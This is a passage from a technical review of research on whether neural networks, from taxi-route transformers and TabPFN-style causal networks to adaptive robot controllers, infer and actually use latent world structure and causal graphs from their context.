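The edits worked in the bottleneck model, which is good evidence that it inferred the hidden rules from context and used them. So the second network can use the summary in familiar conditions, even if it misapplies a similar summary to distant inputs in regression. The edits didn't work in the standard transformer, though it predicted just as well as the bottleneck model. It may still represent the rules, spread over many layers and positions where the search could miss them.

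### Accurate predictions from an incomplete map

Another series of experiments tested whether models that predicted very well had learned the structure behind their data. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each sequence gave an origin and a destination, followed by compass directions such as "north" or "southwest". The models never saw a map. The context was the ride so far, and the model had to choose each turn immediately. The street map was the same in every ride, so the hidden variable to infer from context was the taxi's current location.

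Almost every turn the models predicted was legal, and probes could usually recover the taxi's location from the models' activations. But legal turns are weak evidence that a model has a correct map. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that ignores the board and picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

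They therefore used a stricter test, called compression. If two routes lead to the same intersection and the taxi has the same destination, a model with a correct map should allow the same onward routes after both. They also tested detours by sometimes replacing the model's chosen turn with the legal turn to which it assigned the lowest probability. The streets had not changed, and the replacement appeared in the model's context.

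| Routes used in training | Location read by probe | Compression score | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% of turns replaced | Valid routes, 75% of turns replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 91% | 0.10 | 99% | 6% | 0% |
| Shortest paths with varied street lengths | 92% | 0.05 | 96% | 4% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 99% | 100% | 51% |

The model trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path for 97% of new pairs of origin and destination, but replacing 1% of its turns reduced its share of valid routes to 66%. The model trained on random walks, which ran all over the city, was far more robust. As in the regression experiments, performance on unusual cases depended more on the variety of the training data than on accuracy in ordinary cases.

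### Planets without Newton

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) trained a transformer on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Each sequence came from a different system, so the transformer had to work out from its context how the planets in that system moved. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in their positions.

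Good predictions of this kind don't require Newton's laws. In the simulations, each planet follows an ellipse around its star, a pattern Kepler described before Newton explained it. The latent task could therefore be just the ellipse's shape and the planet's speed along it, without masses or forces.

Vafa and colleagues tested this by training the transformer further to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which should be

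$$F\propto\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the star, and $r$ is the distance between them. They then searched for the simplest formula that matched the transformer's predictions. On five samples of solar systems, they found five different formulas, all wrong. One was $F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. A simple method that received the true masses, distances and velocities led to the correct law every time.

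The main experiment is not an entirely fair test of the transformer, because a planet's orbit reveals almost nothing about its mass. A heavy planet and a light one with the same position and velocity follow practically the same path. To compensate, Vafa and colleagues included two force values from each test system in the training data. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose masses can be inferred from their motions, and the formula was still wrong.

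This further training changed the weights, so it doesn't test in-context adaptation. But it shows that a model can adapt in context to a new solar system without having the quantities needed to answer another question about that system. Probing might not reveal the difference. Vafa and colleagues point out that if several descriptions of a situation can be read from the same activations, a probe can't show which one the model relies on.

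Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest an alternative to learning the full state. When they trained models further on new tasks, the models tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. This grouping preserves the information about which moves are legal next, but it may be of little use for working out which player has more pieces.

### A second look at the taxi model

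The 2024 study concluded that the taxi models were very far from recovering the map of New York. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) found a detailed map in the activations of the model trained on random walks.

They averaged the model's activations at each intersection and subtracted the overall average, which gave a direction in activation space for every intersection. These directions identified the taxi's location with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections. Separate probes predicted which intersection each legal move would lead to, with 89% accuracy at intersections left out of their training.

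To check whether the model used this map, they edited its representation of the taxi's location. When the taxi was one move from its destination, they subtracted the direction representing its real location and added the direction for another intersection that was also one move away but required a different turn. In 200 such cases, the model chose the correct turn for the new location 93% of the time, compared with 0% without the edit and 8% with the directions of random intersections. This is much stronger evidence than a probe alone, because changing the represented location produced the turn that the map predicts.

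Beckmann and colleagues trace the model's failure on detours to overlap among the directions that represent its 4,516 intersections, which are packed into a small part of its activation space. When a ride has been long but is still far from its destination, which is rare in training, the signal for the true location weakens and the signal for a wrong intersection can exceed it. Intersections with the same legal moves have similar directions, as in the Othello result. But this model also has a detailed map, and the grouping helps somewhat, because mistaking one such intersection for another usually still leads to a legal turn.

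Their explanation also applies to the compression test. They examined 146 pairs of routes in which both routes ended at the same intersection. The model's activations gave the correct location after both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. Its mistakes came later, as the rides became longer and more unusual.

When Beckmann and colleagues continually strengthened the signal for the correct location, the model's success rate on their version of the detour test rose from 63% to 72%, and its compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. Poor tracking of location therefore accounts for part of the problem, but the model still failed on many detours. The method also requires knowing the taxi's true location beforehand.

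The taxi model failed in almost the opposite way from the model in Mittal and colleagues' regression tasks. That model had the right latent variable and improved when the researchers supplied the rule for using it. The taxi model could use its map, but it improved when given a clearer value of the latent variable. Someone who saw only the wrong answers could mistake one kind of failure for the other.

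The original conclusion holds up better for the models trained on shortest paths. By the same measure, their activations identified the location reliably at only 13% to 17% of intersections. Yet these models found excellent routes when nothing unexpected happened.

### Supplying a causal graph

If a network doesn't learn the structure it needs, researchers could try to provide it. In *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, Ghosh (2026) did this for networks that predict what happens next when several simulated agents pass through doors or avoid each other in a corridor. The networks' context was a short history of states and actions. A causal discovery algorithm estimated a graph from the training recordings, and some of the networks used this graph as a gate to weaken inputs with little apparent causal influence. A comparison network received no graph.

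Across 1,240 trained models, errors in the graph had almost no correlation (−0.01) with prediction errors when the agents behaved in adversarial ways not seen in training, once the analysis held fixed how often the agents in the training recordings acted at random. Without that control, the correlation was 0.59, and it was 0.69 for the comparison network, which had never received a graph. Ghosh traced both of these correlations to the random actions, which made it easier to discover the graph and to learn how the environment worked.

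Ghosh then tested the networks on seven altered layouts without retraining them. Overall, the graph gave no consistent advantage, whatever the amount of randomness in training. Ghosh attributes this to the gate, which hardly restricted the networks. In the room with two doors, it left 21 or 22 of the 29 inputs open, because nearly every variable affects something. The useful information is which input affects which output, and a gate that treats an input the same way for all outputs can't express that. The experiment is weak evidence against causal models in general, because the networks received only a crude version of the graph and no mechanisms.

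The graph helped in some conditions. In a stretched version of the room, where the networks saw only part of the state, the gate reduced the error to 0.53 times the comparison network's. When the networks saw the full state, the gate made predictions worse.

In another test, Ghosh swapped which door was open, creating a situation that was impossible under the task's rules. None of the networks predicted the doors well, but the gated network's error on the agents' own movements was less than 1% of the comparison network's. The gate had kept misleading information about the doors out of a prediction that didn't need it. The sparse mechanism shift hypothesis would lead us to expect this kind of benefit.

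The graph made no difference when Ghosh changed only the rule for movement, so that an agent walking into a wall reappeared on the opposite side of the room. A graph records which variables affect the agent's next position, but doesn't contain the new rule. The graph also had little to improve, because even the network without one predicted about as accurately as before the change.

### Would larger models do better?

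Many of these networks are small and trained on one kind of data, so a general-purpose language model might make better use of what it infers. Vafa and colleagues included a small test of this, covering five solar systems, in their study of orbits. They gave three reasoning models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's positions at 450 times and the force at ten of them, and asked for the missing values. The prompt said the planet was orbiting a sun, but not that the values were forces. The masses within a solar system stay the same, so a model that recognised the inverse-square law could have calculated every answer from one of the given values. Most of the predictions were poor, and none of the models' answers led to Newton's law.

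In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) placed unrelated words on a hidden grid and gave language models a long sequence of words generated by a random walk between neighbours. As earlier research had found, the models' activations gradually came to reflect the grid, with neighbouring words closer together. The researchers call such a representation "deployable" if it plays a causal role in the model's response, and "inert" if it can be read from the activations but the model doesn't use it.

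After the walk, the prompt gave up to ten examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two squares below it, and the model had to apply the rule to another word. Each prompt had a new grid, which the model had to use immediately. Four open-weight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters did badly, with a best accuracy of about 40%, on the smallest grids. For rules that moved only one square, choosing at random among neighbours seen in the walk would give about 30%.

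The rule itself was not the main obstacle. When the prompt listed every word's coordinates, some of the models exceeded 75% on the smallest grids. Lepori and colleagues also found that the words' activations reflected the grid less accurately in the examples of the rule than during the walk, so the models had represented the grid but had not carried it over to the examples, where they needed it.

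GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which reason in writing before they answer, did better when the words were arranged in a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. The Gemini models answered almost perfectly when given the coordinates, so they could apply the structure once they were told it. Newer models may be better at inferring it. A test of whether they use it should include a task on the grid that they couldn't do by repeating steps from the walk.

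## Models trained on many simulated causal systems

Ghosh gave networks a causal graph and found no consistent benefit. Other researchers withhold the graph and train one network on tables from millions of different causal systems, so it must infer each system's behavior from its table. Because the designers know exactly which causal models generated the training data, these networks are well suited to testing for causal inference from context.

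### Prior-fitted networks

A prior-fitted network (PFN) is a transformer that reads a whole table as its context and fills in missing labels in a single pass. The best known is TabPFN. Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024), in *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, describe its training, which repeats these steps:

1. Draw a random causal model, with a graph, a function for each variable and random noise.
2. Generate a table from it. Choose some variables at random as features and one as the label, and leave out the rest.
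3. Show the network some rows with their labels and other rows without.
4. Adjust the weights to make the missing labels more probable.

Helli and colleagues trained their network on about 31 million simulated tables in this way. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network can use a table of real diagnosed patients to predict a new patient's diagnosis. In the Bayesian account of in-context learning, the simulator defines the prior, and the latent task is the causal model that generated the table.

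A network can do well in this training without inferring causal models. The loss depends only on the predicted labels, which can be the same whether the label is a cause or an effect of the features, as in the symptom example. Ordinary TabPFN training also has no shift between context and query, because the rows to be predicted come from the same distribution as the labelled ones.

### Simulated drift

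Helli and colleagues added shifts to the simulator. In each table, a few randomly chosen causal links change in strength over time, and a second random causal model determines how. Depending on where the features and the label are in the causal graph, these changes can produce covariate shift, label shift or a change in the relation between features and label. The network receives the period in which each row was recorded, but no description of what changed.

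The labelled examples in the context come only from earlier periods, and the network has to predict labels in later ones, so it must continue a trend. Helli and colleagues tested it on 18 datasets and compared it with whichever of several baselines scored best on each measure. In the table, an AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 means a perfect ranking of cases.

| Later periods | Strongest baseline | Drift-Resilient TabPFN |
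|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 8 artificial datasets | 66.5% | 75.4% |
| Accuracy, 10 real datasets | 71.2% | 73.6% |
| AUC, 8 artificial datasets | 0.749 | 0.844 |
| AUC, 10 real datasets | 0.820 | 0.822 |

On real data, the difference in AUC is within the margin of error, and in familiar periods the new network was slightly less accurate than ordinary TabPFN (81.4% compared with 82.2%). Helli and colleagues attribute the larger gains on artificial data partly to stronger shifts in that data, and add that real shifts are often more complex and harder to extrapolate.

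Most of the improvement seems to come from the simulated drift, since a special encoding of time contributed little. On one artificial dataset, the classes moved steadily across the plane. The drift-trained network moved its boundary between them through three unseen periods, while ordinary TabPFN mostly kept the old boundary, even though it also received the period numbers. But a network can follow a moving boundary without identifying the mechanism that moves it, and Helli and colleagues didn't test whether theirs had done so. The network also has no trend to continue if an outbreak begins after the last labelled period.

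### Hidden interventions within one table

Half of the training tables in *TAFFY* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) combine several environments, and the rest each come from a single causal model. Each combined table has equal numbers of rows from two to four environments, which are the original causal model and altered versions of it. Three kinds of alteration resample the rows to change the mix of labels, the mix of inputs, or the inputs that go with each label. The other two are hard and soft interventions on about 5% of the variables, but never on the label.

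The network receives no labels showing which environment each row belongs to or whether an intervention took place, so all the interventions are latent. The simulator picks each alteration at random, so about 17% of training tables contain a soft intervention.

Li, Song and colleagues ranked versions of their network by accuracy against four other tabular models on classification datasets. An average rank of 1 would mean a version beat all four on every dataset. Adding the mixed tables improved the average rank from 2.40 to 2.17, and repeating some of the network's layers improved it further to 2.07. The experiment added all five alterations at once, so it can't show whether the soft interventions contributed anything.

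Another version trained on the same kinds of environments, but with each in its own table. It finished training with a worse rank, so the network seems to benefit from contrasts within a table. However, neither comparison measures adaptation to a new environment. During training, the rows to be predicted come from the same mixture of environments as the labelled rows, and the benchmarks are ordinary prediction tasks. TAFFY had the best average rank in all 11 benchmark collections tested, but a network could achieve this by finding the input-output relation more efficiently. Li, Song and colleagues don't train it to recover the causal graph or to tell the environments apart.

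### Predicting the effect of an announced intervention

*Do-PFN* (Robertson, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) changed the network's prediction target to the simulated outcome of an intervention. The network reads a table of cases recorded without any intervention, in which one column is a yes-or-no treatment. It then receives a new case and a query specifying an intervention that sets the treatment to "yes" or "no". For example, given a survey of headaches, such a network would predict how long a headache would last if a doctor assigned aspirin, even though everyone surveyed chose for themselves whether to take it.

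Do-PFN's setting is close to that of Richens and Everitt's theorem, because the network is told the intervention, sees no examples of its results in the context, and has to answer in a single pass. But the range of shifts is much narrower, since Do-PFN handles interventions on only one treatment variable.

Robertson and colleagues prove that their training minimises

$$\mathbb E\Bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(y\mid do(t),x,\psi)\,\|\,q_\theta(y\mid do(t),x,D)\bigr)\Bigr],$$

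where $\psi$ is the simulated causal model, $D$ the table, $x$ the new case's features, $t$ the assigned treatment and $q_\theta$ the network's forecast. The forecast can depend on $D$ but not on $\psi$. If two causal models could have produced the same table, the network must therefore give one forecast for both. Robertson and colleagues point out that this does not make every causal effect possible to estimate. When the data leave an effect open, a good forecast should be uncertain.

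Do-PFN did about as well as methods that received the true causal graph, and significantly better than standard regression. The tests used more than 1,000 simulated tables from six kinds of graph, some with variables hidden from the network.

### When the data cannot orient the arrow

The ideal forecast is an average over causal graphs. Dhir, Diaconu and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Interventional Distributions with Uncertain Causal Graphs through Meta-Learning*, start from a formula that, once the mechanisms in each graph have been averaged out, reads

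$$p(y\mid do(x),D)=\sum_G p(G\mid D)\;p(y\mid do(x),D,G).$$

This is the mixture formula for latent tasks, with causal graphs $G$ as the tasks.

For example, suppose two hormones, A and B, are normally distributed in untreated patients, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Suppose also that the simulator contains two equally common systems that fit this description, one in which A causes B and one in which B causes A. A drug now fixes A at 2.

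| After the drug | A causes B | B causes A | Average over both graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of B | 1.6 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Chance that B exceeds 1 | 84% | 16% | 50% |

The two systems generate identical data on untreated patients, so each graph keeps a weight of one half however many patients the table contains. The right output is therefore the mixture in the last column. Its 50% forecast is wrong in both systems, but it is the best one available when the data can't distinguish them. Its average log loss is 1 bit per patient, compared with about 1.45 bits for a method that picks one graph at random and predicts from that graph alone.

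Calculating the average directly is rarely practical, because even ten variables allow about $4\times10^{18}$ graphs without loops. Dhir and colleagues' network, MACE-TNP, learns to output the average without listing any graphs. Like Do-PFN, it trains on simulated tables and the simulated outcomes of interventions. In simple cases where the researchers could calculate the exact answer, the network's forecasts converged to it.

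Sauter, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025) prove in *ACTIVA* that, with unlimited data and an ideal network, the target of their training is a mixture of this kind, weighted by how often the simulator produces each system. When they gave a trained network data that fitted two causal models equally well, it produced the predicted mixture. They contrast ACTIVA with earlier work, including the CausalPFN network, that gives a distribution over the possible sizes of one effect. ACTIVA predicts the joint distribution of all the variables after the intervention, so a user could read off the chance that a drug helps without causing a side effect.

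These networks can therefore answer well on average without settling on one graph. They can be exactly right if every graph that fits the data gives the same answer. When the graphs disagree, a network can have a low average loss but high regret after some interventions. Suppose an agent scores a point for correctly predicting whether B will exceed 1. If it has seen data only from untreated patients, it has to give the same prediction in both systems, and a firm prediction loses 0.68 points in one of them. To do well in both, it must know which way the arrow points, as we would expect from Richens and Everitt's theorem. Data from three patients who had received the drug would typically raise the odds of the right graph to at least 80 to 1, but Do-PFN, MACE-TNP and ACTIVA don't take such data as context.

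### Reading graphs from TabPFN

TabPFN never has to predict the effect of an intervention, but its activations could still contain the causal graph. To test this, *Does TabPFN Understand Causal Structures?* (2025) trained a decoder to predict every arrow in the graph from the activations of a frozen TabPFN v2. The test tables had 5 to 20 variables. Half the rows came from interventions, and the input marked which variable the simulator had changed.

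The decoder found the arrows better than three statistical methods for causal discovery (GIES, IGSP and DCDI). Its AUC came close to that of AVICI, a network trained specifically for this task. But its average precision fell as the number of variables grew, meaning that more of its most confident predictions were false arrows.

The decoder has millions of adjustable weights, so it could have done the causal inference itself. *Does TabPFN Understand Causal Structures?* therefore repeated the experiment using a TabPFN with random weights, the inputs to TabPFN's main layers, and a TabPFN trained to predict badly. The decoder did worse in each case, so TabPFN's training adds usable information about the graph. The decoder's design also strongly affected its performance, so it is hard to say how much of the graph was already in the activations.

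Li, Al Jorf and colleagues (2026), in *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts*, used a simpler test. They ran TabPFN on simulated systems with 5 to 12 variables and measured how well its attention to a feature predicted whether the feature was a direct cause of the label. The AUC for 300 linear systems was as follows.

| Task | Layer 0 | Layer 4 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.94 |
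| Regression | 0.49 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

These scores show that TabPFN finds the features that matter for prediction, but not that it can distinguish causes from effects. The label was always the last variable in the causal order, so no feature could be its effect. Such a label depends only on its direct causes once all the other variables are known, and an ordinary linear regression would pick out the same features. For arrows between features, which matter less for predicting the label, a probe that combined all the attention heads in a layer scored only 0.60 to 0.68.

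Other work also suggests that the input-output relation is easier to find in these networks than the causal graph. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) reports that probes can often read the coefficients of a linear relation from TabPFN's middle layers. Training a network to output a graph should make it more likely to store one. In *A Causal Foundation Model for Structure and Outcome Prediction* (2026), Zhu, Mansoldo and colleagues trained a network called TabPFN-CFM to output the graph and the effects of interventions. It identified the graph's arrows with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.69 for the best of five other methods.

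### Does the graph help under shift?

TabPFN was deliberately trained on causal data, and the decoder results show that its activations contain some information about the causal graph. Neither fact shows that the network needs this information to handle a shift. A direct test would remove the information from the activations and check whether predictions fail after a shift but stay accurate without one. None of these studies ran that test. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) edited activations in TabPFN 2.5 and found individual attention heads that the predictions depend on, but it linked them to steps in calculating the answer, not to arrows in the causal graph.

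Two experiments instead supplied causal information. Li, Al Jorf and colleagues strengthened the attention that a frozen TabPFN gives to the direct and indirect causes of the label. In 144 simulated systems with a changed mechanism, this raised the AUC after the shift by 0.011, or by 0.029 when they tuned the method on data with a matching shift. Using a random graph in place of the causal one gave no improvement. In other simulations, deleting all the non-causal features lowered the AUC by 0.105 on average, which agrees with Nastl and Hardt's finding that such features are usually worth keeping. In data from real patients with spinal cord injuries, strengthening the attention to causes brought no reliable gain. Li, Al Jorf and colleagues attribute this to the small number of patients and to the kind of shift, which seemed to change only the inputs.

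Zhu and colleagues gave TabPFN-CFM the true graph as an extra input. Its squared error in predicting the effects of interventions fell from 0.765 to 0.739, while its error in ordinary prediction hardly changed (0.537 and 0.538). The best baseline without a graph had an error of 0.885 for interventions. So the graph helped with interventions, as expected from theory, but the network had most of its advantage over that baseline without it.

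The probing results may not hold for newer versions. TabPFN had reached version 3.5 by September 2026, according to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026).

### Outside the simulator's range

Training does not guarantee that a PFN will work on data its simulator could not have produced, such as data with an unfamiliar relation between cause and effect. In Zhu and colleagues' test, the simulated functions had a different mathematical form than in training, and TabPFN-CFM still beat the other methods. Sauter and colleagues tested ACTIVA beyond its training range only by changing the simulator's parameters.

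A shift between the context and the query can harm predictions more if the network was never trained on one. Li, Al Jorf and colleagues gave TabPFN protein measurements from 1,800 untreated cells and had it predict the activity of the protein P38 in 600 cells treated with a chemical that affects PKA, one of P38's direct causes. The table left out PKA, and nothing in the context indicated the treatment. TabPFN's AUC fell from 0.69 in untreated cells to 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. Strengthening its attention to a cause of P38 that was still in the table raised the AUC to only 0.55, even though the researchers used the test data to choose the best strength.

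An unfamiliar causal structure can cause errors that are much harder to notice. Suppose neither hormone in the earlier example affects the other, and a third, unrecorded hormone drives both. Fixing A at 2 has no effect on B, so the chance that B exceeds 1 is 16%. A network whose simulator contained only the two original systems would still output 50%, however many untreated patients it was given data on. If the simulator had included all three systems equally often, the output would be 39%. MACE-TNP's simulator leaves out hidden common causes, while those of Do-PFN and TabPFN-CFM include them.

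Testing such a network on ordinary predictions wouldn't expose the error, because all three systems generate the same data until somebody intervenes. Zhu and colleagues compared methods on a dataset of Amazon sales, with intervention outcomes generated from an established causal graph. The method with the lowest error in ordinary prediction (0.001) fits separate models to treated and untreated cases. Its error after an intervention was 0.964, about twice that of TabPFN-CFM (0.455), which was one of the least accurate methods in ordinary prediction.

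## Agents that learn what changed by acting

Do-PFN and similar networks can't determine which of two correlated hormones causes the other, because their only input is records of untreated patients. An agent that can change one of the hormones can usually determine this from a single patient.

### One forced change

As before, hormones A and B each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Suppose an agent forces A up to 5. If A causes B, B will be close to 4, with a standard deviation of 0.6. If B causes A, B will still have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the agent starts with even odds on the two possibilities and then measures B at 4, the odds become about 5,000 to 1 that A causes B. If it measures B at 0 instead, they become more than two billion to 1 that B causes A.

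An untreated patient with an A of 5 should also have a B close to 4, whether A causes B or B causes A, so this patient's chart could be identical to the treated patient's. The agent learns more from the treated patient only because it knows that it set A, which rules out B as the explanation for A's value. In the vaccine example, somebody had to tell the model which variable had changed, but an agent can get this from the record of its own actions.

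Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) give a general rule in *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World*. A set of interventions identifies a causal graph if, for every arrow, at least one intervention changes the variable at one end but not the other. If an unrecorded third hormone might drive both hormones A and B, the agent needs a second experiment that forces B. If forcing A doesn't affect B and forcing B doesn't affect A, neither hormone causes the other.

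### Learning to experiment

In *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*, Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested whether a network could learn to run such experiments without being taught causal reasoning. They used reinforcement learning to train a recurrent network on random causal graphs with five variables, one of them hidden. Every episode had a new graph, whose arrows had weights of 1 or −1. At each of four steps, the agent could set a visible variable to 5 and see how the others responded. The environment then set one visible variable to −5 and told the agent which, and the agent had to pick the variable with the highest value. Its reward was the value of the variable it picked. The test kept the network's weights fixed and used 408 graphs that had not occurred in training, even with the variables relabelled.

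Picking at random earns −1.25 on average, and avoiding the variable at −5 earns about 0. Two simple learners without memory scored −1.247 and 0.080. To do reliably better, an agent has to use what it saw in the first four steps. Agents that chose their own experiments earned significantly more than agents that experimented at random. Dasgupta and colleagues also trained an agent that could only ask for cases in which a variable happened to equal 5. The agent that chose its own experiments did only marginally better than that agent overall (p = 0.06), but clearly better (p = 0.00001) when the variable in the final question shared a hidden cause with another variable.

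An agent could pass this test without inferring any causal arrows. Effects in these graphs are proportional to their causes, so setting a variable to −5 has the opposite effect of setting it to 5. An agent that has tried each visible variable once can recall the matching experiment and pick the variable that was lowest. Dasgupta and colleagues used −5 to stop agents from memorising results, but changing the sign does little to prevent this.

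The agent that could not intervene provides better evidence of causal inference. It scored higher than the best possible reasoner that knows every correlation but no causes (p = 0.00006). The advantage appeared only when the variable in the final question had a parent, which is when seeing a value and setting it have different implications. The agent could infer causes without intervening because every variable in the simulator had the same amount of noise. If X causes Y with a weight of 1, cases with X at 5 have Y near 5, but cases with Y at 5 have X near 2.5. The two hormones show no such asymmetry. The agent therefore relied on a regularity of its training environments, as a Bayesian with the right prior would.

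### Learning from somebody else's experiments

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether a model has to experiment during training. They trained a transformer-based agent to imitate recordings of an expert. In each recording, the expert changed each of five variables once, then made the change that would most increase a target variable. Variable D never affected variable E in training, even indirectly. In the tests, E depended mainly on D, and the agent had to run its own experiments to discover this.

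The agent earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices also matched the expert's more closely than did those of a rule that repeats whichever experiment changed the target most, or reverses it if the target fell. That rule is much like the shortcut for Dasgupta and colleagues' test, but it is less reliable here because the variables shrink negative values to a fifth of their size, so opposite changes no longer have opposite effects. When Lampinen and colleagues removed this asymmetry, the simple rules came closer to the expert and the agent's lead over them narrowed.

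Agents needed to experiment at test time. Those that could only watch the system did much worse, even on familiar kinds of graph. More varied training also helped. The agent coped well with the new link from D to E when its training recordings covered 1,277 graph structures. It did less well with 428, and with 195 it overfitted and did poorly.

Imitation works here partly because the expert based its decisions on experiments the learner could also see. Suppose instead that a model learns from the records of doctors who give a drug mostly to patients who look very ill, but the records don't include how the patients looked. The model may learn that a prescription is a sign of severe illness. If it later prescribes the drug itself, it may treat its own decision as evidence that the patient is very ill. An agent's actions help it identify causes only if it treats them as interventions.

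In both studies, the context is a few experiments, the agent must answer right after them, and the causal graph itself varies. But each episode begins with a new system and a free period for experiments, so the agent doesn't have to detect when to start learning again.

More recent tests limit the number of experiments. *CausaLab* (2026) gives an agent old measurements and a fixed number of interventions, then scores its prediction and its causal hypothesis, so a shortcut like the one above would not be enough. *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (2026) compares language models with and without interventions. It includes a baseline that guesses graphs without using the data, because guesses can score well when a graph has many arrows. In *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026), a small language model learns to choose the next experiment, but its prompt already contains the causal graph,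 so only the mechanisms are left to discover.

### A robot hand with a changing cube

Robots also run experiments simply by moving. If a wheel isn't turning, it might be locked, or the robot might not have commanded it to turn. A robot that has just sent the command can tell which is true.

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI's robotics team trained a recurrent network in simulations that varied the cube's size and mass, gravity and many other conditions. With its weights fixed, the network then controlled a real robot hand. To study how the network adapted, the team ran 10,000 simulated trials in which the hand had to flip the cube 50 times. Flips eventually took about 4 seconds, 1.6 seconds less than the first flip.

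When the team wiped the network's memory after the tenth flip, the next flip took longer, although nothing in the environment had changed. The network must have been using something it remembered. When the team changed the physics and left the memory intact, the hand became more likely to fail than after a memory wipe, probably because it was still acting on what it had learned about the old physics. The network also adapted to a joint that stopped working partway through a trial, but never did quite as well as in trials where the joint had been broken from the start.

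The team then used probes to predict from the network's memory whether each physical quantity was above or below average. At the start of a trial the probes were no better than guessing. Within seconds, accuracy rose above 80% for the cube's size but reached only 50–60% for its mass. A similar network that turned a solid block stored more about mass. The team suggests this is because the network tossed the block, which required pushing with the right force.

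A finer probe chose among eight size ranges. Its uncertainty fell from 3 bits to about 2, equivalent to narrowing eight equally likely ranges to four, and then stopped falling. OpenAI's team concludes that the network stores only as much as it needs to act well. We would expect this from the theorem about what an agent's memory must distinguish, but the probe's training may also have contributed to the plateau, because the team trained it only on memories from 4.8 seconds into a trial.

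### Summarising a change without identifying it

In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) tested more directly how much a controller has to identify. Their method, Rapid Motor Adaptation, controls a four-legged robot. In simulation, 17 numbers describe the load and its position, the strength of each of 12 motors, the friction and the height of the ground. One network compresses these into a vector of eight numbers, $z$, which a second network uses to choose the robot's movements. The two networks train together, so $z$ comes to contain whatever helps the robot walk.

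A real robot doesn't receive the 17 numbers. A third network therefore learns to estimate $z$ from the last half second of commands and movements:

$$\hat z_t=\phi(x_{t-50:t-1},\,a_{t-50:t-1}),$$

where $x$ is the state of the robot's body and $a$ its actions. The shift is announced while the first two networks learn to walk, and unannounced when the robot is in use.

Kumar and colleagues compared this with a controller that estimates the 17 numbers directly. In simulated tests, the conditions changed about once every 100 steps.

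| Controller | What it knows about the conditions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One policy for all conditions | Nothing | 62.4% |
| Explicit identification | Estimates of all 17 numbers | 56.5% |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation | An estimate of the eight-number summary | 73.5% |
| Expert | The true summary | 76.2% |

Estimating every physical quantity worked worse than ignoring them all. Kumar and colleagues explain that different physical changes can have identical effects on the robot's movements, so half a second of history may not be enough to tell them apart. For example, a leg may lag because its motor is weak or because its load is heavy. If the remedy is to push harder in both cases, the controller doesn't need to identify the cause.

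A drone shows exactly what such a summary can leave out. If its propellers produce an upward thrust $T$ and its mass is $m$, its upward acceleration is

$$\frac{T}{m}-g,$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. A 1 kg drone with a maximum thrust of 30 newtons climbs exactly like a 2 kg drone with 60 newtons. No record of their vertical movements can distinguish them, and the same commands work for both.

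Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025), in *RAPTOR*, found this kind of summary in a recurrent network with only 2,084 parameters. The network flew ten real drones weighing between 32 grams and 2.4 kilograms. It had not been trained to estimate any physical quantity, but a linear probe of its internal state explained 95% of the variation in thrust-to-weight ratio among simulated drones.

The missing information matters if somebody then attaches a 1 kg parcel. The small drone's maximum thrust falls to 15 newtons per kilogram, and the large drone's to 20. A controller needs the drone's mass, or something equivalent, to respond correctly as soon as it is informed of the parcel, as with Richens and Everitt's announced shifts. It doesn't need this if it can detect the drone sinking and correct for it, which is adaptation from fresh data. When Eschmann and colleagues rested a tool on top of a flying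 drone, their network quickly adjusted and held the drone's height.

### Longer memories and larger changes

Half a second of history is too little for some changes. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained a transformer on about 100,000 randomly generated robots and let it remember earlier attempts, including falls. When they locked one knee of a walking four-legged robot, it tipped forward, shifted its weight and was walking on three legs after two or three seconds. Training had included no three-legged robots. In a harder test, the robot had to balance on two legs without ankle motors. It fell on the first attempt but walked steadily on the third.

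On ten unfamiliar robots in simulation, the transformer covered an average of 96% of the distance to its goal, or 98% if it first had five seconds to practise. Another transformer received a partial description of each robot's body but remembered only the last 64 steps. It averaged 78%, so the description did not make up for the shorter history.

Liu, Pathak and Agarwal also found that the network's internal states were at first similar for four humanoid robots, but formed a separate cluster for each robot within five seconds. The clusters don't show whether the network represented legs, joints and masses separately.

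### Looking for changes in the causal graph

The robots mostly had to handle changes in the strength of familiar effects. Zhao and colleagues study environments in which arrows in the causal graph appear and disappear. For example, pushing a locked door does nothing, so the arrow from "push" to "open" exists only when the door is unlocked.

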